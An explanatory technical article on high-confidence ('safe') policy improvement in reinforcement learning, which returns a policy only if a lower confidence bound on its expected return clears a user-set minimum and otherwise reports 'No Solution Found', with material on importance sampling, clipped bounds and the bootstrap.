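# Reinforcement learning that returns a policy with a guaranteed minimum expected return, or reports "No Solution Found"

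## What are policies, returns and past data, and why might an algorithm decline to answer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program chooses an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and chooses again. The aim is to find a decision rule that earns a high total score. Most reinforcement learning algorithms return a new decision rule however little data they had to learn from. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm for which the user sets a minimum average performance and a tolerated probability of error. It returns either a new decision rule or the message "No Solution Found" (NSF).

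### Two kinds of advertisement, ten visits

In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) tested the method on a simple simulated website. A visitor comes to the site up to ten times, a limit Thomas chose because few people returned more often. At each visit the site shows an advertisement from one of two groups, and the visitor either clicks it or does not. Ten numbers summarise what the company knows about the visitor, and the site updates them after every visit. The simulator was based on real data from a Fortune 20 company.

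A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the visitor's ten numbers, and the actions are the two groups of advertisements. One policy shows each group with probability 0.5 to every visitor. Another might show the first group with probability 0.9 to people who were on the site yesterday and with probability 0.2 to everyone else. In Thomas's setting the probabilities depend only on the current situation, so earlier visits can affect them only if the ten numbers include information about those visits.

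Each click earns a *reward* of 1 and each visit without a click a reward of 0. A *trajectory* is the full record of one visitor's situations, the advertisements shown and the rewards. Its *return* is the total reward. Many applications multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. In the advertising example γ is 1, so a click on the tenth visit counts as much as one on the first.

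Scoring whole trajectories matters because a policy can affect whether people come back. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, compares two imaginary policies. Under the first, half of all visitors click and nobody returns, which gives 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor. Under the second, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, which gives only 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. A system that treats every visit as a new person would choose the first policy and get a third as many clicks per visitor.

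### Returns on a scale from 0 to 1

Applications count reward in clicks, points or days of survival, and the statistical tools behind the method need non-negative numbers with a known floor. The 2015 papers therefore rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}R_t - G_{\text{lb}}}{G_{\text{ub}} - G_{\text{lb}}}$$

Here R_t is the reward at step t, L is the largest possible number of steps, and G_lb and G_ub are lower and upper bounds on the discounted total. On the website the total is always between 0 and 10, so a visitor who clicks twice in ten visits has a return of 0.2.

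The two bounds must be correct but don't have to be tight, though loose bounds make the scale hard to read. Another of Thomas's test problems is a maze on a 4×4 grid, where a step earns between −10 and +10 points and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Thomas uses −1,000 and 109 as bounds. A direct walk to the goal that collects 7 points then has a return of about 0.91, while a policy that wanders for all 100 steps and loses a point at each one still gets 0.81. A minimum of 0.8 would therefore allow a policy that never reaches the goal, even though 0.8 sounds high. Anyone who sets a minimum on this scale has to work out what it means in points first.

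### The expected return, which nobody can look up

A single visitor's return is mostly luck, so a company wants to know a policy's *expected return*, J(π), which is the average return over endlessly many trajectories. (The 2015 papers use the symbol ρ(π).) In the simulator, about 2.7 of every 1,000 visits led to a click under the policy that shows both groups equally often, about 4.3 under the policy that Thomas treated as the current one, and about 5.0 under an improved policy. The rescaled return is the number of clicks divided by ten, so these rates, 0.0027, 0.0043 and 0.0050, are also the expected returns.

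Thomas could give such figures only because a simulator costs almost nothing to run. The value for the improved policy is a very precise estimate, averaged over 2 million simulated visitors. A real company can't do this. J(π) depends on how people react to what they see, and the algorithm has only a finite number of examples of those reactions, with no description of how people react in general.

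A small sample can make the worse of two policies look better. Suppose that each visit leads to a click independently of the others. A thousand visitors with ten visits each would then produce about 43 clicks on average under the current policy and about 50 under the improved one, but chance typically moves either count by six or seven. If the company ran both policies on a thousand visitors each, the worse policy would look at least as good in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. With a hundred thousand visitors each, the average gap would be about 635 clicks, and chance would almost never hide it.

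Thomas and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's estimated return from its true expected return, which they call "unknown and often unknowable". Their algorithm uses estimates to decide which policy looks most promising, but its guarantee to the user is about the true expected return.

### Learning from a record that is already complete

The comparison above assumed that the company could run both policies, but often it would rather not. Thomas's motivating case is the treatment of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow some policy for treating patients, and an algorithm could analyse past cases and propose a different one. Finding out by trial whether the new policy is worse would mean treating patients with it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists other applications in which the same concern has held back new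 policies, including the automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol and the control of neural prostheses. In advertising the harm is financial, and a bad policy loses money quickly on a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

The algorithm therefore receives a fixed set of trajectories and collects no more before it answers, which the 2015 papers call the *batch* setting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that some authors also use "batch" for methods that gather new data between rounds, and that "off-policy" methods, which learn from other policies' data, often keep interacting with the world as well. "Offline" is the least ambiguous word for learning only from a fixed data set.

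A *behaviour policy* is any policy that produced some of the recorded trajectories. There may be several, and each trajectory is labelled with the one that produced it. The algorithm needs these labels because it evaluates a policy that has never run by using trajectories from policies that have. It reweights each trajectory according to how probable its actions were under the new policy and under the behaviour policy. This requires the behaviour policy's actual probabilities, which a log of the actions alone does not contain.

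Companies can arrange for this in advance. Theocharous and colleagues used records from two banks whose websites assigned each new visitor, for the rest of the campaign, to either a targeting strategy or a policy that picked offers at random. The random policy produced about 20,000 of some 200,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 of 4 million at the second. A bank loses some clicks by showing random offers, but it gets data in which every offer had a known chance of appearing, including offers that the targeting strategy would rarely have shown.

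### An algorithm with one kind of output, and an algorithm with two

Given such a record, an ordinary algorithm outputs the policy with the highest estimated return. But an estimate based on little data can be high by chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this using a single choice among several options with random rewards. A poor option that appears only a few times in the data can have the highest estimate, even when the data contain plenty of evidence that another option is good.

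Suppose a site has shown one advertisement 10,000 times and recorded 50 clicks, a rate of 0.5%. It has also shown forty other advertisements 20 times each, and all forty have a true click rate of 0.27%. Each of the forty has about a 5% chance of getting at least one click in its 20 showings, so about two of them will. One click in 20 showings is a recorded rate of 5%, ten times that of the first advertisement, so an algorithm that ranks advertisements by estimated rate will pick one of those two even though the first is better.

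A common fix is to rank the options by a cautious lower bound on their reward instead of by the estimated reward, which penalizes options with little data. This protects against the mistake just described, but the algorithm still outputs the top-ranked option, even if every lower bound is far below what the user could accept.

An algorithm that cannot decline to answer may return a solution that breaks the user's requirements. UMass' *Plotting*, a tutorial page from a University of Massachusetts group, shows this on a prediction task outside reinforcement learning, with an artificial requirement that the mean squared error of the predictions lie between 1.25 and 2.0. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, returned a solution at every data size from 32 to 65,536 examples, but its solutions frequently broke the lower limit because the method cannot take that limit into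 account. The tutorial's other algorithm tests its solution before returning it. It returned nothing when data was scarce, and a solution in about 80% of trials when there was more. It broke the lower limit in at most 0.5% of trials, below the 10% the user had allowed.

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, trace the idea that a learning system should sometimes abstain to Chow's 1970 work on classification, in which a classifier withholds its label whenever the risk of a wrong one exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. They argue that methods for learning treatment rules have mostly lacked this option and force a decision even when the evidence is weak. Under the policy their method learns, some patients are treated, some are not, and the rest are referred to an expert or a safe default. The 2015 algorithm abstains on the policy as a whole, so a user who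 receives NSF has no new policy for anyone.

The user gives the algorithm three inputs. The first is the data, a set of trajectories with the behaviour policy that generated each one. The second is the *minimum return*, J_min, the lowest expected return the user will accept from a new policy. The third is the *error probability*, δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose true expected return is below J_min. (The 2015 papers call δ the confidence level, although confidence usually means 1−δ.) In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set J_min to an estimate of the existing policy's return and δ to 0.05.

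The algorithm outputs either one policy or NSF. For the website, the company might supply the records of 100,000 visitors, a J_min of 0.0043 and a δ of 0.05. A returned policy has passed a test against that minimum, so the company can consider using it. NSF means that no policy passed. There may still be a better policy than the current one, and the same algorithm might return it with more data or a lower J_min.

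### Where the idea came from

Thomas and his two co-authors on the 2015 papers all had posts at Adobe Research, and Thomas was also finishing a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Adobe sells software that picks advertisements for other companies' websites. The standard approach at the time maximised the chance of a click on the current visit. Reinforcement learning could bring more clicks over a visitor's whole history, but a client had little reason to use a policy that no one had ever run. Thomas and colleagues argued in their paper on evaluation that, because estimates from past data were known to vary widely, an estimate without a stated confidence was not enough to justify deployment.

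That paper dealt with half of the problem, computing a lower bound on the expected return of a policy that somebody had already proposed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published in July 2015, added the search for a policy and the option of returning none. Thomas and colleagues knew of one earlier line of work with a comparable guarantee, conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002. Its purpose was theoretical, and when they applied it to a small maze, it needed more trajectories to change the policy once than their own experiments used from start to finish.

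Thomas's dissertation, submitted that September, renamed the algorithm from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement". He wrote that the old name wrongly implied that the user could count on an improvement, because an algorithm that may return NSF does not guarantee any change. By then researchers at Adobe were using the lower bounds to assess new policies and working to transfer the technique to a product team.

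Later work applies similar guarantees to other kinds of message. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Cornell, Meta and Netflix, studies which users of a large consumer technology company should receive text messages. The algorithm makes one decision per person, so each trajectory is one step long. The company wants to keep people active and to limit the cost of the messages. The user of the algorithm can therefore set a separate minimum for each outcome that must not get worse, with one error probability covering them all.

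## What exactly is guaranteed with probability 1−δ?

Thomas calls a policy *good* if its expected return is at least J_min and *bad* if it is lower. An algorithm is *safe*, in his sense, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(A(D) \neq \text{NSF} \ \text{ and } \ J(A(D)) < J_{\min}\big) \le \delta$$

where D is the recorded data and A(D) is the algorithm's output. The formula limits the probability of two things happening together: the algorithm returns a policy, and that policy is bad. With δ = 0.05, this happens in at most 5% of uses. In all other uses the algorithm returns either a good policy or NSF, in any proportion. (The dissertation prints this formula with "less than δ". Its text and the paper by Thomas and colleagues have "at most δ", which the counterexample below also needs.)

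### Which quantities are fixed and which are random

J_min, δ and the behaviour policies are fixed, and so is the unknown way that visitors respond to advertisements or patients respond to drugs. The output is random only because it depends on the trajectories, which are random. If the website repeatedly ran the same behaviour policies on 100,000 new visitors and gave each record to the algorithm with the same J_min and δ, a poor policy would look good in some records because of a few lucky clicks. The guarantee is that the algorithm would return a policy with an expected return below J_min for at most a share δ of the records.

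The guarantee has to hold whatever the visitors are like. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) defines this requirement for a simpler setting with one decision per person. There, an algorithm is valid only if it gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ for every possible set of treatment effects and every sample size. A user with little data therefore has the same protection as a user with a lot, but can expect NSF more often.

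The probability applies to the procedure, not to the result computed from a particular data set. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who is asked for a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's expected return and computes 0.8. It would be wrong to report that the expected return is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the expected return is a fixed number that either reaches 0.8 or doesn't. The researcher can report 0.8 as a 95% confidence lower bound, which means that the method produces a bound above the true expected return in at most 5% of uses.

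### Why a returned policy may still be bad with high probability

The guarantee also doesn't imply that a returned policy is good with confidence 1−δ, for a reason unrelated to the difference between probability and confidence. Thomas shows this with an algorithm that ignores the data and returns NSF with probability 1−δ and some policy otherwise. It returns a bad policy with probability at most δ, so it is safe for every J_min, even if every policy it returns is bad.

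Now suppose the user sets J_min higher than the expected return of the best possible policy. On the website, this could be 0.9, or nine clicks in ten visits. Every policy is then bad. In 1,000 uses with δ = 0.05, the algorithm returns NSF about 950 times and a bad policy about 50 times. It satisfies the definition even though every policy it returns is bad.

Even if an algorithm tests its policies on data and rarely returns a bad one, a large share of the policies it returns can be bad. Suppose it runs 1,000 times, each time producing one candidate policy and testing it. In 900 runs the candidate is bad and passes the test with probability 0.05. In the other 100 the candidate is good and passes with probability 0.5. On average, 45 bad candidates and 50 good ones pass. The algorithm has then returned a bad policy in 4.5% of all runs, which is within the limit of 5%, but 45 of the 95 policies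 it returned, or 47%, are bad.

The test has worked as intended, since its lower confidence bound is too high for at most 5% of the candidates tested. But a candidate passes only if its bound is high, so bounds that are too high are much more common among the candidates that pass than among all candidates tested.

### What a user would need to know to judge a returned policy

The share of bad policies among those returned depends on three numbers. Write b for the share of candidates that are bad, α for the probability that a bad candidate passes, and p for the probability that a good candidate passes. Then

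$$\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{returned}) = \frac{b\,\alpha}{b\,\alpha + (1-b)\,p}$$

The guarantee limits only the product bα. With α at 0.05, the share of returned policies that are bad ranges from under 1% to 90%:

| Share of candidates that are bad | Good candidates pass with probability 0.9 | … 0.5 | … 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% | 47% | 90% |

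A user who receives a policy does not know b or p. The share of bad candidates, b, depends on how well the algorithm searches and how high J_min is. If no policy in the search can reach J_min, b is 1 and every returned policy is bad. The probability that a good candidate passes, p, depends on the amount of data and how far the candidate's expected return is above J_min. When p is as low as 0.05, good and bad candidates are equally likely to pass, so passing the test is no evidence that a policy is good.

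The value α = 0.05 is a worst case. Some ways of computing the bound are so cautious that the bound is wrong far less often than δ allows. In a simulation with a heavily skewed distribution, Thomas found that his exact method never set the bound above the true mean in a million trials. A policy whose expected return is far below J_min is also normally less likely to pass than one that narrowly misses it, so many of the 45 bad policies in the example might be only slightly too weak. Under the definition, however, a policy that falls slightly short of J_min counts the same as a disastrous one.

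Another limit requires less information. The probability that a returned policy is bad is at most δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. If an algorithm with δ = 0.05 returns a policy in 80% of uses, at most 6.25% of its policies are bad. If it returns one in 9.5% of uses, as in the example, the limit is 53%. If it returns one in 5% of uses or less, as in Thomas's counterexample, there is no limit. An organisation that has run the algorithm on many similar problems can estimate this probability from how often it received a policy, and can then judge the next policy better than a first-time user can.

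### An algorithm that always answers NSF

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is safe by this definition, because it never returns a bad policy. Thomas points this out and concludes that building a safe algorithm is neither difficult nor particularly interesting. He wants an algorithm that is safe and also often returns good policies. The definition covers only safety, so how often an algorithm returns good policies has to be measured in experiments. In one of his experiments, the algorithms returned a policy in every trial with 5,000 trajectories.

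Sawarni and colleagues later measured the two properties separately. They report a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the existing one, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning a better one. They compared their own method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm and a simpler method on artificial data, with δ = 0.05. Their method's mistake rate stayed at or below 0.05 over more than 2,000 repetitions. It also had the highest improvement rate with 1,000 samples or more, but the simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. Both rates are shares of all runs, so the share of returned policies that were worse than the existing one is the mistake rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

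Bastani and colleagues measure how much data a problem needs by counting the samples after which a valid algorithm, which gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ, also abstains with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, such an algorithm gives an answer in at least 95% of uses and a wrong one in at most 5%. At most 5.3% of its answers are therefore wrong, which is close to the 5% bound over all uses.

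Without an assumption about the size of the treatment effect, nobody can compute how many samples are needed to find a policy that beats treating everyone alike. In one model, this number grows with the square of σ/τ, where σ measures the noise in the outcomes and τ is the smallest treatment effect the algorithm has to detect, so halving τ requires four times the data. A safe algorithm can stay within its error limit without knowing τ because it can return "No Solution Found".

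Their framework has one symbol for "not confident enough to answer", which corresponds to No Solution Found, and another for "confident that no improving policy exists". The 2015 algorithm has no equivalent of the second symbol.

### Conservative policy iteration and the change of name

Thomas thinks the name he dropped, "high confidence policy improvement", describes what conservative policy iteration (CPI) does. With high probability, CPI improves the policy, provided the current policy is far enough from the best one. The 2015 algorithm guarantees only that it is unlikely to make the policy worse.

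In each round, CPI runs the current policy for a set number of time steps and uses the data to compute a new policy. It then runs the current policy again for a set number of trajectories and analyses the new policy statistically. Depending on the result, it either stops or adopts the new policy and starts the next round. With high probability, every policy it adopts is better than the one before. The theory fixes the amount of data for each round in advance, whereas the 2015 algorithm uses whatever data is available to determine whether to return a policy.

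For a finite set of policies Π, the number of time steps in the first part of a round is of the order of

$$\frac{A^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log|\Pi| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where A is the number of actions, H is the length of the problem and ε controls how close to the best policy CPI gets before it stops. The expression leaves out a constant factor, which a user can recover only by working through the proofs. Thomas calls his own comparison unfair to CPI, because its authors did not expect anyone to run it with these numbers.

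Conservative policy iteration (CPI) also needs a *restart distribution*, which Kakade and Langford assume in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It lets the algorithm start again from a state drawn from a particular distribution. This is easy in a simulator, but a hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier stage of a disease. Large problems also require a function such as a neural network in place of a table with one entry per state. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of CPI for this case yet guarantees that every step improves the policy.

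The terminology remained inconsistent after the new name was introduced. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses "safe policy improvement" for a different guarantee: with probability above 1−δ, the new policy's expected return is at most a tolerated loss ζ below that of the behaviour policy. One algorithm for this problem departs from the behaviour policy only in situations where it has enough data, and the user can compute the required amount from ζ and δ. Because the algorithm always returns a policy, it is correct here to say that "the returned policy is acceptable with probability 1−δ". However, an acceptable policy may be slightly worse than the behaviour policy, and where data are scarce the new policy will largely copy it.

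### Probably approximately correct learning

A second family of methods also fixes the amount of data in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1−δ, the policy it outputs after a specified number of episodes has an expected return within ε of the best possible. Such an algorithm does not need a "No Solution Found" output.

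The tolerance ε is necessary because an algorithm that had to find exactly the best policy, and answer only when confident, might never answer. Bastani and colleagues note that if two treatments work equally well for some type of person, no amount of data makes an algorithm confident about which to assign.

The number of episodes required is large even for small problems. With S situations, A actions and episodes of H steps, it is on the order of SAH³/ε² when the algorithm can explore freely. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that achieves this rate, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In Thomas's maze, S is 16, A is 4 and H is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and ε is 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total, the formula gives 64 million episodes, before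 constants and logarithmic factors.

Thomas made a similar comparison in 2015. A 2012 PAC algorithm needed about 10¹⁷ time steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy in a maze like his, while his own methods found a first improvement after about 1,000. However, those 1,000 steps achieved much less. The improvement was observed in an experiment, and his guarantee would also have allowed the methods to return NSF.

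Users of the 2015 algorithm want to avoid exploring freely. For a fixed record, Steier explains, the amount of data needed also depends on how well the record covers the situations that a good policy would reach. If it leaves some out entirely, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions. A PAC guarantee is also relative to the best possible policy. If the best treatment policy has an expected return of 0.6 and the hospital needs 0.7, a PAC algorithm will still return a policy whose expected return is close to 0.6. A safe algorithm with J_min = 0.7 will return a policy that falls short with probability at most δ, and will otherwise return NSF.

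### A minimum for the average is not a minimum for each episode

All the guarantees above concern the expected return, so a good policy can still produce many bad episodes. Suppose that a policy on the website has an expected return of exactly 0.0043, the J_min of the earlier example, which makes it a good policy. Suppose also that every visitor comes ten times. If clicks are independent, about 96% of visitors never click, and their return is 0, which is below J_min.

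Guaranteeing only the expected return is harmless in advertising, but it may not be in medicine. One treatment policy might give every patient a return of 0.7, while another gives nine patients in ten a return of 0.8 and the tenth a return of 0. Both are good policies for J_min = 0.7, and the algorithm may favor the second because its expected return is higher, at 0.72.

Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, instead looks for the policy with the highest probability that a single episode's return reaches a threshold. The method adds the return the episode still needs to the description of each situation. It gives a reward of 1 when that amount reaches zero and no reward before. Without discounting, the expected return of this new problem is the probability of reaching the threshold, so standard algorithms can maximise it.

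Farhi applies this to finding a route through a road network with random travel times. At one junction, the policy takes a shorter but riskier road if less than about 17 units of time remain, and a longer but more reliable one if more remain. In another example, the best policy arrives on time with probability 0.36 when the traveller has 80 units of time and 0.84 when the traveller has 90. These probabilities reflect the randomness of a single journey, whereas a confidence level like 1−δ reflects the randomness of the sample from which an algorithm learned. Farhi trained the policy for a small network on 20 million episodes, far more than a hospital or an advertiser could record.

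Thomas requires only that a return lie between 0 and 1, so a user may define it as 1 if a patient's outcome reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the share of patients who reach the threshold. With J_min = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 0.05 probability that the algorithm returns a policy under which fewer than 90% of patients reach the threshold.

*SMC-ES* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with two separate probabilities. With confidence at least 1−δ, the chance that an episode breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum is at most ε. The algorithm outputs this minimum, so the user does not set it beforehand.

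Other methods, such as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), keep the deployed policy's expected loss at or below a limit α, with the expectation taken over both the data used to choose the policy and what happens afterwards. For example, if a procedure returns a flawless policy in nine uses out of ten and a policy that errs half the time in the tenth, its average error is 0.05, so it meets a limit of α = 0.05. It would fail a guarantee in the style of the 2015 papers with the same limit on errors and δ = 0.05, because one use in ten produces a policy that exceeds the limit, and δ allows only one in twenty.

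## How can past data bound the return of a policy that has never been run?

The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues returns a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its expected return is at least J_min. To compute this bound for a policy that has never been run, the algorithm reweights the recorded returns so that their average estimates the new policy's expected return, then subtracts a margin for sampling error.

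### Importance sampling

On a single visit to the website, the old policy shows each of two groups of advertisements with probability 0.5, while the new one shows group A with probability 0.75 and group B with probability 0.25. Suppose that 1% of visitors click on A and 0.2% on B. The new policy would then earn 0.8 clicks per hundred visits. A appears in half of the recorded visits but would appear in three quarters under the new policy, so each visit with A should count 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times, and each visit with B 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.8%, which matches the new policy's click rate even though that policy has never been run.

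This is *importance sampling*, and it works the same way for whole trajectories. Write Pr(τ | π) for the probability of trajectory τ under policy π, and G(τ) for its return. Multiplying and dividing by the probability under the old policy gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{new}})\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{old}})\;\frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{new}})}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{old}})}\;G(\tau)$$

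The right-hand side is the average, over trajectories from the old policy, of the return times a ratio. That ratio is the *importance weight*. It looks impossible to compute, because the probability of a trajectory depends on how visitors behave, which nobody knows. But the probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for rewards and next situations. The environment's factors are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel:

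$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the action at step t. The formula uses only the recorded data and the definitions of the two policies. When several behaviour policies produced the data, the denominator for each trajectory uses the policy that produced it, and the expected value of every weighted return is still J(π_new).

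The new policy may sometimes choose an action that the old one never chose in that situation. The data then contain no record of what follows, so the weighted average leaves out the return those trajectories would have earned. Because returns are never negative, on average the estimate may be too low but not too high. Thomas proves this and notes that a lower bound computed from the estimate remains valid, though it becomes less useful the more such actions there are.

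### Why long episodes are hard

A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the new policy chooses the recorded action 1.5 times as often as the old one at each of ten steps, the trajectory's weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. In the advertising example, one visitor in 1,024 saw group A on all ten visits, and that visitor counts as much as 58 visitors with a weight of 1. The average weight is still 1, so small weights must offset the large ones, and about 83% of the other visitors have a weight below 1.

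| Steps | Largest weight | Share of trajectories with that weight | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 in about a million | 9.3 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in about 10³⁰ | 70,000 |

Importance sampling succeeded in one of Thomas's maze tests and failed in another. In the first, he used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random to estimate the expected return of a new policy, which was truly 0.900. The weighted returns also averaged 0.900, even though about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. In the second, the new policy was nearly deterministic and its typical path was very rare under the old policy, where the trajectory that mattered most had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. After 4 million trajectories, none of the estimators he compared had moved far towards the right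 value.

*Per-decision* importance sampling avoids some of this variance by leaving out the ratios for later decisions. A click on the third visit cannot depend on the advertisements shown later, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. This method can produce negative estimates on the rescaled returns, but the bound described below requires estimates of at least zero. Thomas derived a normalised version whose estimates are never negative. Its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times lower than that of ordinary importance sampling.

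### From an average to a lower bound

Let X_1, …, X_n be the weighted returns. Their average is correct in expectation, but the average from any one dataset may be too high, so the algorithm must calculate how much to subtract from it.

No amount of data is enough to bound a mean without some restriction on the values. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that if the values can come from any distribution with a finite mean, a valid test of the mean is no better than ignoring the data. An enormous negative value with a tiny probability could greatly lower the true mean, yet never appear in the sample. A lower bound is possible for weighted returns because they cannot be negative. The returns lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are ratios of probabilities.

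The best-known margin comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If every value lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1−δ the true mean is at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The problem is that b, the largest possible value, can be far larger than any value observed. In their paper on evaluation, Thomas and colleagues computed b for 20-step episodes of a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest among 100,000 recorded trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The expected return must lie between 0 and 1, and the 95% lower bounds on it were as follows.

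| Method | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | standard deviation, and largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | all observed values, including the largest | 0.055 |
| Clipped bound of 2015 | standard deviation and a chosen threshold | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound does not depend on the billion because it uses only observed values. But it requires all values to have the same distribution, so it works only if a single behaviour policy produced all the data.

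### The clipped bound

Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return above a threshold c by c and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the result. With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's expected return is at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(X_i, c)\;-\;\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\;-\;s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the clipped values. The last term is the usual margin for sampling error and shrinks with √n. The middle term covers the error in s itself and the effect of a few values near c. It shrinks faster, with n, but it is proportional to c.

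Clipping changes the quantity that the data estimate, but the bound still holds because clipping never raises a value and so never raises the mean. A lower bound on the mean of the clipped returns is therefore also a lower bound on the mean of the original returns. The clipped values lie between 0 and c, so c replaces the billion as the upper limit.

Lowering the threshold c shrinks the margin but also lowers the average. In the mountain car data, the best c was around 100. For the ten-visit example, suppose every visitor's return is exactly 0.70, so the true expected return is also 0.70, and the record contains 400 visitors with the usual mix of weights. Without clipping, c has to be about 40 and the bound is about −0.45. With c = 4.5, the average falls to about 0.58, but the margin shrinks enough to raise the bound to 0.34.

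The threshold must be chosen without using the values to which the formula is applied. If someone computes the bound for many thresholds on the same data and keeps the highest result, they will tend to keep one that is too high by chance, and the probability of error can exceed δ. The proof also no longer holds, because it assumes that the clipped values are independent and have a fixed range. Bottou and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2013, which used the fifth-largest weight in the data as the threshold and set larger weights to zero. Thomas classifies their method as approximate because its threshold depends on the data.

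The 2015 algorithm therefore splits the data into a small part and the rest. It uses the small part to compute the mean and standard deviation for each possible c, predicts what the formula would give on the rest, and picks the c with the highest prediction. It then applies the formula once to the rest, using that c. The 2015 papers used a twentieth of the values for the small part. Thomas used a fifth in the dissertation and noted that this can waste at most 20% of the data. This split is separate from the one between the data used to choose the candidate policy and the data used for the safety test.

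With 100,000 simulated visitors and per-decision weights, the clipped lower bound on the return of Thomas's improved advertising policy was 0.00447 at 95% confidence, above the current policy's 0.00432. This exact method therefore provided enough evidence for the new policy using data from an old one.

### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

The clipped bound holds for every distribution of non-negative values, so its margin is wide. Two methods from ordinary statistics give narrower margins but rely on stronger assumptions.

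A one-sided *Student's t-test* uses the lower bound

$$\bar{X} - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where X̄ is the mean of the unclipped values, s is now their standard deviation, and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. The formula is exact if the sample mean has a normal distribution. The central limit theorem says that this becomes approximately true as n grows. Statisticians often treat 30 values as enough, but with weights like those above it can take far more.

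The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of the sample mean from the data. The program draws n values at random from the sample, with replacement, and records their mean. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses a low percentile of the 2,000 means as the bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa (for "bias-corrected and accelerated"), which adjusts the percentile to correct for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that resampling the data resembles collecting new data, but a rare kind of trajectory that is missing from the data is also missing from every resample.

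Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on either method "semi-safe". They defend such algorithms by noting that the environment may not fit the mathematical model exactly, for example because it changes over time. In that case, with many trajectories, assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed may be a smaller error than assuming that the environment fits the model. They also point out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa.

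The bootstrap can also bound estimates that the exact inequalities cannot handle, such as those from *weighted* importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This makes the estimate biased but reduces its variance, often by several orders of magnitude in Thomas's tests. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the old policy earned. With little data, the estimate therefore stays close to the old policy's performance, so a worse new policy can look about as good as the old one, which is the mistake a safety test is meant to prevent. Thomas advises using the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling only if the user can accept a lower bound on the higher of the new policy's expected return and that of the best behaviour policy.

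### Four hundred returns

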